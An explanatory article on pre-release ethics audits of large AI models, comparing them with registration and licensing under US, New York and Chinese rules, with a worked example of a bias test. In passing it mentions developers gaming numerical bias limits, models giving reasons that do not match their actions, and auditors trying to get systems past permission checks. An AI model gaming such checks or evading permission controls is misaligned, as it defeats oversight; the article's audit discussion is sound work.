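# Ethics audits of large AI models before release, and how they relate to registration

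## What audits, registration and licensing are

An ethics audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured examination of the model and the company that built it against stated ethical criteria, such as fairness, privacy, human control and the balance of benefit and harm. It ends in a reasoned judgement. Registration is a simpler act in which a developer files required information about itself, its model or its service with an authority. The two are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. Lawmakers have begun to write both into rules for the largest models, sometimes in the same bill.

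### Large models and their release

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that developers train on huge collections of text to produce the most likely continuation of whatever a user types. There is no agreed threshold for "large". *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers measure size by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), some by the amount of training text, and some by both.

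Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on severe risks from AI, bases its definition partly on computation. It defines a "frontier model" as one that a developer trained on broad data, that suits a wide range of tasks, and that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it in July 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a relative standard, under which a general-purpose system is at the frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A fixed computation threshold is easier to check against training records, but it becomes outdated as the field advances. The relative standard avoids this problem, but someone has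 to rank the models before anyone knows who is covered.

Deployment means putting a model to use, but its definitions differ too. Under the House bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. Brundage and colleagues also count use inside the company. The difference matters for any audit "before release" because a developer may use a model on its own code for months before a customer sees it.

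### What makes an examination an audit

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They distinguish auditing from the smaller activities of evaluation, which measures some property of a model or organisation, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. A technical evaluation might show that a model answers 82% of a set of medical questions correctly. That figure becomes part of an audit once an auditor compares it with a criterion and draws a conclusion.

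*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an external audit to determine an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. By this definition, an impact assessment, which a company usually carries out internally, is not an audit. Mökander and colleagues require only that the auditor evaluate the evidence independently and communicate the result.

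The word "audit" also leaves the criteria open, and much of what is now called an audit has little to do with ethics in the broad sense. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of safety and security, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is narrower still. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Mökander and colleagues come closest to an ethics audit, since their starting list of risks includes discrimination, leaks of private information and misinformation. Their auditors would see a problem if a model gave worse legal advice to speakers of a minority dialect, while an auditor working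 under the FRONTIER Act would have no reason to check for this.

In an ethics review, the form used in Chinese rules, a committee considers a project on ethical grounds and decides whether to approve, change or refuse it. Unlike an audit, the review can be based on a plan, before there is anything to audit. An auditor's finding also does not by itself permit or forbid anything.

### Registration, filing and licensing

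Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made an early case for registration on its own. Developers would tell the government in confidence about each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the models and data files themselves. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed the idea into a central database with about a dozen fields, including the computing power used, the amount, type and origin of the training data, and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would register each model before public release and confirm or correct its entry twice a year.

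Actual registration law can require far less. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a developer to give its names, addresses, owners and three contact people. The state office may prescribe further information, but the section itself requires nothing about training data or any other aspect of a model. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office has already opened registration. Filing, China's form of registration for algorithms and generative AI services, goes further because the authority examines the documents.

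Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Hadfield and colleagues give the examples of lawyers, who need a licence to advise clients, and hospitals, which need one to admit patients. Registration can also be a condition of an activity, which makes it resemble licensing. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement on file, and Hadfield and colleagues would outlaw the use of unregistered models altogether. But a registrant meets its duty by submitting true and complete information and paying any fee, whereas an applicant for a licence must wait for an official who can refuse on the merits.

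### An audit and a registration compared

| | Registration | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the developer, and what has it built? | Does the developer or model meet the stated criteria? |
| Who answers | The developer | The auditor |
| Evidence | The developer's own statements | Tests, internal records, interviews |
| Judgement | Usually none on the merits | Yes, with reasons |
| After a bad answer | A penalty for missing or false information | Findings and corrective steps; sometimes delay or a penalty |
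| What the public sees | Often a list of names; sometimes nothing | Anything from nothing to a detailed report |

Most of the cost of an audit comes from gathering evidence. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of sources an auditor might use, including board minutes, records of computing use, versions of the model without its usual safeguards, and interviews with the staff who run a process. They also grade access to the model. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the weights (the trained parameters) and other internal workings. Even white-box access to a finished model may not be enough. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that tampering with training data can leave no perceptible trace in the final model, so auditors also have to examine the process that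 produced it.

The consequences of registration and audits differ in kind as well as in size. New York's penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. A developer that files an accurate statement owes no penalty under this rule, however troubling its model. A bad audit finding concerns the developer's conduct itself. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a company might respond to one: carry on regardless, delay certain actions until it has fixed the key areas, or delay them until it has fixed everything.

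What is made public also varies. New York will publish a list of registered developers without their contact details. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

### Who carries out an audit

Writers on auditing speak of first, second and third parties, but they agree only about first-party audits, which a company conducts on itself. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one conducted by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying, and a third-party audit as one conducted by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead uses "second party" for contractors working with the developer and "third party" for organisations that have no contract with it. *From Transparency to Accountability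 and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and reserves "third party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others the company has not hired.

An accounting firm that a developer pays to examine it may be called a third party, a second party or an external auditor, depending on the author. The most workable definition of a third-party audit is an audit by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. Who pays the auditor is a separate question that also matters. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pay its auditor, but would forbid either from holding a financial interest in the other and would ban payment that depends on the audit's result.

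More independent auditors also tend to have less access. Mökander and colleagues observe that internal auditors can see a company's processes but run a higher risk of collusion, while outsiders are more credible but often lack access. A journalist who probes a public chatbot is fully independent of the company, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that such work does not conventionally count as an audit.

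### Compliance and adequacy

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had one in May 2025.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what a law or its own policy requires. Homewood and colleagues call this a "review" when the standard is voluntary, because "audit" suggests more formality and a higher level of assurance. In one method they describe, the auditor turns the framework into a list of controls and checks each one. If the policy promises a test for weapons knowledge before every release, the auditor looks for the test, its date and the person who signed it off. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the developer's measures are good enough, regardless of what its policy requires.

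A developer can keep its promises without testing its model well, for example by promising one cursory test and running it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well, because if a company claims only to have "thought about safety" before release, an auditor can confirm the claim and learn almost nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would need a compliance audit every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuing adequacy assessments, with a report at least every six months. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers, would carry these out. Compliance auditors would need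 only basic competence, not a licence, according to the commentary site Policy Gradients. Adequacy assessments test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to establish than whether a developer ran a test on time.

Ethical criteria are harder to assess. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a model that satisfies one must fail another. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same model is adequate without either making a mistake. For its verdict to be meaningful, an ethics audit has to state which definition it applies and why.

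### Four ways to combine registration with an audit

Under **registration alone**, the authority only collects information. McKernon and colleagues favor this approach and rule out licensing and mandatory standards within the registry. They argue that governments first need to see what exists, and that reporting existing facts places little burden on developers. The arrangement is cheap, but nobody checks whether a registered model is any good.

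McKernon and colleagues expect a registry to help governments identify the models that other rules cover. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and undergo an annual compliance audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. An official could then compare the list of registrants with the audit reports and see whose is missing. Illinois has also passed a law requiring independent audits of large developers. A registry would miss developers that never register, so Hadfield and colleagues propose making customers liable for using an unregistered model, which would give every buyer a reason to ask whether a model is registered.

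**Registration can require an audit or review first.** China's filing comes close to this, since officials examine documents. An entry on such a register is more informative because it shows that the model passed an audit or review, but the requirement also works much like a licence, since whoever can withhold the pass can keep the model off the market. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system.

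An organization might accept registration in place of a further review. For example, a city hospital might skip its own ethics review of a chatbot because the model is already on a national register. This spares developers from answering the same questions twice. It is sensible if the registering authority examined those questions, but not if it recorded only names and addresses, because then nobody has done the review.

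### One developer, on the form and under audit

Suppose Alderbrook, an invented company large enough for these rules to apply, plans to release a language model in eight weeks. It completes its New York statement in an afternoon, listing its trading names, its offices, everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and three phone contacts.

A registry like the one McKernon and colleagues propose would require more information. Under training data, Alderbrook writes, "About 15 trillion word fragments. Public web pages, licensed books, customer-service transcripts from a commercial partner." Under testing, it lists its scores on four standard tests. These entries are accurate, and the registration is complete.

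An ethics auditor first asks whether the callers knew that their words would train a model, whether the partner's contract allows it, and who removed the names from the transcripts and how. The auditor reads the contract, interviews the engineer who prepared the data, and compares the training logs with the sources that Alderbrook declared. In a random sample of 5,000 transcripts, the auditor finds 40 that still contain a caller's telephone number. The auditor then prompts the finished model to see whether it will repeat such details. It does not do so in a few hundred prompts, but this does not prove that it never will.

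The auditor also asks about the test scores: who chose those four tests, whether Alderbrook ran others and left them out, and whether the version it tested is the one it will release. One of the three contacts on the New York statement is the head of policy, and the auditor asks whether that person could actually stop a release.

The report finds that Alderbrook failed the privacy criterion and recommends that it clean the transcripts and retrain the model before release. Alderbrook's registration needs no correction. A compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act might well have passed the company without reading any transcripts, because its safety framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company had done what it promised on those.

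## What an ethics audit of a large model should examine

Most researchers who write about ethics audits want auditors to examine at least as much as Alderbrook's did, because a model's faults can begin in a company's management or its data, and some appear only after a hospital or school starts using the model. They disagree about how to divide the work and how much an auditor can judge before release.

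### Three layers of audit

Mökander and colleagues propose that outside auditors carry out three linked audits: an audit of the developer's governance, an audit of the trained model before release, and an audit of each application built on it.

Governance auditors review whether the developer's management and quality controls could catch a problem. They also compile a dated record of the developer's decisions about the model's purpose, data, design and tests, and identify who is responsible for what. They need extensive access to staff, documents and training data, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer's directors receive the full report, which normally stays confidential, though regulators and companies that build on the model may get extracts.

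Model auditors cannot test everything, so Mökander and colleagues advise them to choose characteristics that bear on a known social risk, carry over into products built on the model, and can be measured with existing tools. Their four examples are performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected input), information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. For truthfulness they suggest TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 fields, but caution that a high score is weak evidence of truthfulness in any specialised field. Manheim and colleagues point out that questions from old public tests can leak into training data, so a model may be tested on questions it was trained on. Developers can use the results of a model audit to retrain the model or restrict its licence, and other companies can learn about its limitations from them.

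Application auditors first check that a product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and that it fits the uses the developer intended. They then study the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment, before launch and continually afterwards. Mökander and colleagues would make the governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models, but would use application audits more selectively. They want at least a summary of each application audit to be public, and see a role for registries in this, which would then hold audit verdicts as well as names.

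The three audits depend on each other. Suppose model auditors find that a model makes more mistakes in Welsh than in English. When a council builds a benefits helpline on the model, application auditors check whether the council has allowed for this. If the helpline later gives Welsh speakers wrong deadlines, the developer needs the helpline's logs to fix the model, and governance auditors check that someone at the developer receives them.

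Mökander and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. A benchmark may not measure the quality it is named for, since people disagree about what truthfulness or fairness means. They leave open who should do the auditing. Some harms, such as translators losing work to a capable model, call for political reform rather than an audit. They based the plan on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews and did not test it on a real developer, so it shows what an audit could contain but not whether it would find much.

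The plan's treatment of discrimination is its most awkward feature for an audit before release. Mökander and colleagues hold that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country, so they leave most of the checking for it to application audits, which happen when other companies already have the model.

### Auditing from inside the company

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, start the audit earlier, before a model exists, and assign it to the company's own staff. Their process has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

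In the scoping stage, auditors confirm what the product is for and which of the company's ethical principles apply, then assess who might be affected. In the mapping stage, they interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. For the photo booth, the auditors find that the camera would tend to miss people with autism and people from cultures with different habits of smiling. They then collect documents on the model and its data, and find that about 78% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, they try to provoke failures and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

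Reflection means comparing the results with the principles from the first stage. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and turn the automatic trigger off by default, and it might cancel the child-abuse tool. Cancelling is realistic at this point because the company has not yet spent much on the product. An outside auditor who arrives eight weeks before a large model's release has far less chance of stopping it.

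The weakness of an internal audit is that the company writes the principles and employs the auditors. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine. Manheim and colleagues are harsher, comparing a developer that relies on internal audits to a business that refuses an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them. They also want auditors to report any failure they find, even if the developer fixes it during the audit. Under that rule, Alderbrook's 40 telephone numbers would stay in the report after the company had cleaned its transcripts. This seems right, because a reader of the report needs to know how carefully the developer works as well as the model's condition.

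### Working backwards from harm

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, begin with the harm an AI system might do and trace its causes back to the company that built it. This gives them five categories of audit:

- evaluations of the system itself
- security audits, which cover theft and misuse
- deployment audits, which cover who gets access to what, and when
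- training design audits, which cover the plan for a training run
- governance audits

Sharkey and colleagues write about extreme risk and expressly set aside bias and fairness, so an ethics auditor cannot take criteria from them. Two of their ideas are still useful. One is the "affordance", a resource or opportunity that lets a system act on the world, such as internet access. They want a new audit whenever a system's affordances change. If a clinic connects an audited chatbot to its patient records, for example, the model stays the same, but the connection creates a privacy risk that the earlier audit does not cover.

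Behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something, but they cannot prove that it is unable to. A few hundred prompts that revealed no problems could not prove that Alderbrook's model had none, so an honest report has to state how thoroughly the auditor tested it.

### Ten subjects and the evidence for each

These proposals cover most of what an ethics audit needs to examine, but unevenly. Mökander and colleagues list discrimination, privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious use, users' misplaced trust in human-like systems, and the effects of automation and energy use. Manheim and colleagues add the sources of training data and the people who curate it. Raji and colleagues note that many companies' charters already promise human control. China's rules on ethics review have six criteria. A reasonable list for a large model has ten subjects.

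| Subject | What the auditor asks | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and consent | Did the developer have permission to use this material? | An inventory of sources, the licences and contracts, and the developer's handling of opt-out requests |
| Labour | Who labelled and filtered the data, and on what terms? | Contractors' pay and hours records; private interviews with workers |
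| Bias | Does the model treat people differently because of their group? | Paired prompts; error rates by group, language and dialect |
| Privacy | Will the model reveal personal details? | Attempts to extract rare strings known to be in the training data |
| Truthfulness | How often is the model wrong, and how bad are the worst errors? | Unpublished questions with known answers, including some from specialised fields |
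| Manipulation | Does the model change people's views or choices without their noticing? | Controlled experiments that measure views before and after |
| Vulnerable users | What happens to children, or to people in crisis? | Long simulated conversations that clinicians assess; complaints from a limited release |
| Human control | Can a person stop or correct the system? | Timed drills; attempts to get the system past its permission checks |
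| Accountability | Who answers for a failure? | A signed release decision; one past complaint, followed from start to finish |
| Environmental cost | How much energy and water do training and use consume? | Meter readings, not estimates |

Before release, an auditor can use records to answer questions about data, labour and the energy used in training, because those events are over. The auditor should establish only the facts. On copyright, Manheim and colleagues would have auditors establish whether protected works were in the training data and what the developer did to keep them out, and leave regulators and the public to decide what the rules should be.

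Labour receives the least attention of the ten. A developer may know very little about the people who label its data because a contractor employs them. The auditor therefore needs the right to see the contractor's records too. Mökander and colleagues list environmental impact as a risk, but none of their four example characteristics measures it.

Bias, privacy, truthfulness and human control all require tests on the finished model. Some of these tests require more than chat access. For instance, the auditor needs both the model and its training text to measure how far the model has memorised unusual passages. Human control is easier to test if the developer has built in clear stopping points. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced system should need a person's permission to go online, spend money, run code or start new copies of itself. The auditor can then try to get the system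 to do each of these without permission.

Manipulation and harm to vulnerable users are the hardest to judge in advance. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can shape people's moral views without their noticing. Asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them therefore does not work well, and the auditor has to compare people who received the advice with people who did not. Nobody should run such an experiment on people in crisis, so for them the best evidence before release comes from simulations. The verdict should stay provisional until a small, closely watched release has produced real complaints.

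### From a principle of fairness to a verdict

Suppose the auditor next examines bias in Alderbrook's model. The company's principle is that the model should "treat people fairly", which no one can test as it stands. The auditor turns it into the criterion that an applicant's name should make no difference when the model screens job applications. All the figures that follow are invented.

The auditor writes 2,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name, for example Claire Hughes on one and Amina Yusuf on the other. The auditor uses many names from each group, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. The auditor also sets the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt. The model then decides whether to invite each applicant to an interview.

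It invites both applicants in 770 pairs, neither in 1,030, only the applicant with the English name in 130, and only the one with the Muslim name in 70. The invitation rates are therefore 45% (900 in 2,000) for English names and 42% (840 in 2,000) for Muslim names, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of CVs.

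Whether the model passes depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is no more than 2 points | 3 points | Fail |
| The lower rate is at least four-fifths of the higher | 93% | Pass |
| The name never changes a decision | It changed 200 of 2,000 | Fail |

The auditor cannot determine which row to use by further testing. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a system has to come before it is acceptable. They suggest that ethics could borrow the tolerable-risk thresholds of safety engineering, but they do not propose a number. Choosing one requires a view about how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and for whom. If an employer uses the model to screen a million applications, half from each group, a 3-point gap means about 15,000 fewer interviews for the second group.

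The audit involves other value judgements besides the threshold. One is who bears the burden of proof. The confidence interval includes gaps below 2 points, so the first row is a clear "fail" only if Alderbrook has to prove that its model is fair, not if the auditor has to prove that it is unfair. Another is the auditor's choice to test for identical treatment. Demographic parity, a different definition of fairness, requires equal invitation rates among the people who actually apply. If past discrimination has left one group with less work experience on average, a model that ignores names will invite a smaller share of that group. It can equalise the rates only by treating identical CVs differently, so it cannot meet both standards.

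The auditor should therefore publish the criterion, the threshold and the burden of proof before running the test, with reasons for each. Otherwise, whoever sees the result first can choose the rule that suits them. But Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit on bias tends to become a target, as developers do just enough to get under it. Keeping the names and CVs secret makes the limit harder to game, and so does testing tasks other than hiring.

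### Models without a fixed use

One objection to that last suggestion is that Alderbrook built a model people might use to write poems, summarise contracts or plan holidays, and a test of CV screening may have nothing to do with most of these uses. On this view, auditors should examine products, whose purpose they know, and not the underlying model.

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) reply in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that this is a false choice. A company that buys access to a model cannot repair its training data, so the developer has to address some problems, and it still has to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Mökander and colleagues had earlier suggested two methods for auditing the model itself. Auditors can examine features that do not depend on a use, such as the completeness of the training data. They can also test the model on many likely uses and combine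 the weighted results. Choosing the weights is another value judgement, because someone has to decide how much a biased hiring decision matters compared with a good translation.

Manheim and colleagues go further and suggest that a general model may have to meet the requirements of every field in which people might rely on it. That would be thorough but very expensive, and nobody can list all the fields. As an example, they note that developers assumed models that only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs linked several copies of a model and had them do so.

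The objection rules out a single pass mark for a general-purpose model, but an auditor can still give narrower verdicts, such as "acceptable for drafting text, not acceptable for ranking job applicants without further safeguards". The objection also doesn't apply to the questions about consent, labour and accountability, which have the same answers however people use the model. A developer with an earlier model on the market knows a good deal about how its customers use it, and an auditor can draw test cases from the developer's records.

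### Whether to test moral reasoning

If auditors cannot test every use, they might test whether the model reasons well about right and wrong in general. A model that does this reliably should cope better with situations auditors did not foresee. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for the right reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they regard competence as probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

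Most existing tests do not measure moral competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that researchers tend to use simplified scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, score the verdict but not the reasoning, and neglect whether a model can identify when more information is needed. They propose scoring five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising gaps in the facts. *Position* (2026) adds that current benchmarks mainly check whether models share people's values, and seldom whether they apply moral principles correctly to a case.

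The main difficulty is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem." *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, offers some evidence for this concern. Nearly all the answers used language that psychologists associate with the most advanced stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. Some models gave reasons that did not match the action they chose.

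Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They reused MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of the points a good answer should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models to discuss each dilemma and found the answers inadequate. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

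This shows that the models know which considerations matter, but it shows less about whether they act on them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the considerations from being able to organise an answer. Their figures suggest that the checklist task is too easy to be much use to an auditor. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the points, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Anyone who wants a pass mark should also worry that scores depend on how the checklist is written. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the philosophers' checklist items broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and when they rewrote these items, the same models' scores rose by 18 points on average.

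A developer or regulator mainly needs to know whether a model's judgements are stable, so an auditor does not have to decide whether the model has morals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack moral competence if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and this may well be true. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes to measure competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline and before anyone has settled which values the model should hold. That avoids much of the argument over right answers, though a consistent model can still make wrong judgements.

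An ethics audit should therefore use tests of moral reasoning to find faults, not to set a score that a model must reach. As in the hiring test, the auditor can change a detail that should not matter and see whether the judgement changes. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The auditor can also compare what a model says it ought to do with what it does when it has tools and a task. Serious failures on either test would be a good reason not to use a model for decisions such as allocating organs for transplant. Passing would be much weaker evidence that the model is suitable, since it may only have learned how such answers usually sound.

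### Who sets the standard

In the audit process of Raji and colleagues, the company's own principles serve as the standard because nothing better is available. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that companies may also shape outside standards to suit themselves. It notes that independent bodies have written audit criteria, but that industry has not widely adopted them. Official standards are slow to arrive, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that codes of practice are serving in their place in the European Union while the standards bodies work.

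Manheim and colleagues think that writing more standards could make matters worse, because developers would face a pile of inconsistent documents, many of them out of date. They point out that within about a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images, so a standard written at the start of that period would not have covered much of what mattered by the end. They propose a permanent audit standards board, like the bodies that maintain accounting rules. It would combine broad principles with some minimum rules, issue guidance when new cases arose, and set up working groups for fields such as medicine. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would take part.

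Other writers want a board that supervises the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A similar board for AI could make developers change auditors regularly, discipline auditors who broke the rules, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The paper also favors having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

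The main disagreement is over the role of industry. Manheim and colleagues want developers to take part because they have relevant knowledge and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would set standards for evaluating general-purpose models and vet the evaluators, and whose members would have to be independent of industry. Developers who take part could weaken the standards, but a board without them might ask for tests that do not work on current models. Manheim and colleagues concede that their board would not by itself prevent capture. A sensible compromise would be to let developers give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote.

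Even a good board would leave part of the problem unsolved. It could tell Alderbrook's auditor how many pairs of CVs to use, how to choose the names and how to report the uncertainty, and experts can improve these technical answers over time. But whether a gap of 2 points is tolerable in hiring is not a technical question, and Manheim and colleagues themselves leave substantive requirements to regulators and lawmakers. Until lawmakers set a figure, the auditor will have to choose one and defend it in the report.

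## What Chinese law requires before release

Under the filing system of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, a company must test its own chatbot on at least 1,000 questions before offering it to the public in mainland China, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate set of measures, in force since March 2026, requires ethics committees to review many AI projects, but sets no pass marks. Different authorities run the two systems, and a company goes through them at different times. The main link between them is Article 26 of the ethics measures.

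### Filing and registration

The filing rules apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means services that can influence what the public thinks or get large numbers of people to act. They cover a chatbot open to everyone but not a factory's scheduling software.

Algorithm filing is the oldest requirement. As the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou explain in *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), rules in force since March 2022 require providers of such services to file their recommendation algorithms and carry out a security assessment. The term "recommendation" covers algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make dispatch decisions. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software-generated text, speech, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023 and extended filing to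 companies that supply the technology to providers.

To file an algorithm, a provider reports its name, the type of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment. It has ten working days from launch to do this, so algorithm filing can come after release.

Under interim measures of August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service before launch, and the filing covers the whole service, including the model and its training data. The company applies through its local internet authority and submits the results of a security assessment. An application that only calls a model already on file needs a lighter registration with the local authority. For example, a bank that builds a customer helpline on another company's filed model registers the helpline but does not file the model again. Applications must display the model's name and its filing or launch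 number, prominently or on the product page, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026).

Filing is formally only a record, but it works much like a licence for a public chatbot, which has to display its filing number and so can hardly operate without one.

### The security assessment

The company carries out the security assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The figures usually used in the assessment come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept its general approach.

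| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
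| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main question bank covers 31 risks in five groups. One group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion, separatism and terrorism. Another covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and similar traits. The other three cover unfair commercial practices, violations of other people's rights (including privacy), and inaccuracy in services such as medical advice.

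An auditor can check a model against these figures, but an ethics audit would need more because the 90% mark applies to the whole sample. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each type of discrimination, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 might contain about 25 questions on age. A model that failed all of them could still score 97.5%.

The test also evaluates each answer separately, so it would miss a pattern like the gap in Alderbrook's hiring decisions, each of which might have looked acceptable by itself. The check on training data would probably have missed the telephone numbers too, because they appeared in 0.8% of the sampled transcripts and the standard allows up to 4% of the items in the sample that people read to be unacceptable.

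### How many services have filed

The CAC announces the totals every two months or so.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The business news outlet Yicai reported the next two in *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) and *124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026). The last row comes from the CAC's announcement of 20 November.

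New filings have been steady, at 120 in May and June, 124 in July and August, and 133 in September and October. New registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224 over the same periods. Most of the growth is therefore in applications that are built on other companies' models and go through the lighter procedure. Reviewing applications more lightly is an ethical weakness, since unjust discrimination often appears only in the application.

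The totals count only completed filings. Judging how demanding the process is would also require the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew.

### Who needs an ethics committee

Ethics review comes from a separate set of rules, the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that poses ethical risks. They took effect on 1 December 2023 (Gu Yang, You Pengfei and colleagues, *Companies May Need to Set Up Their Own Ethics Committees*, 2023). In *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review*, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) credit the Measures with two innovations, a list of higher-risk activities and a second review by outside experts.

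The 2026 measures apply this system to AI. Ten government departments issued them jointly, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They were issued on 20 March and took effect the same day under Article 37, according to the Chinese text reprinted in *Qingfeng Wuyu* (2026), the newsletter of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April.

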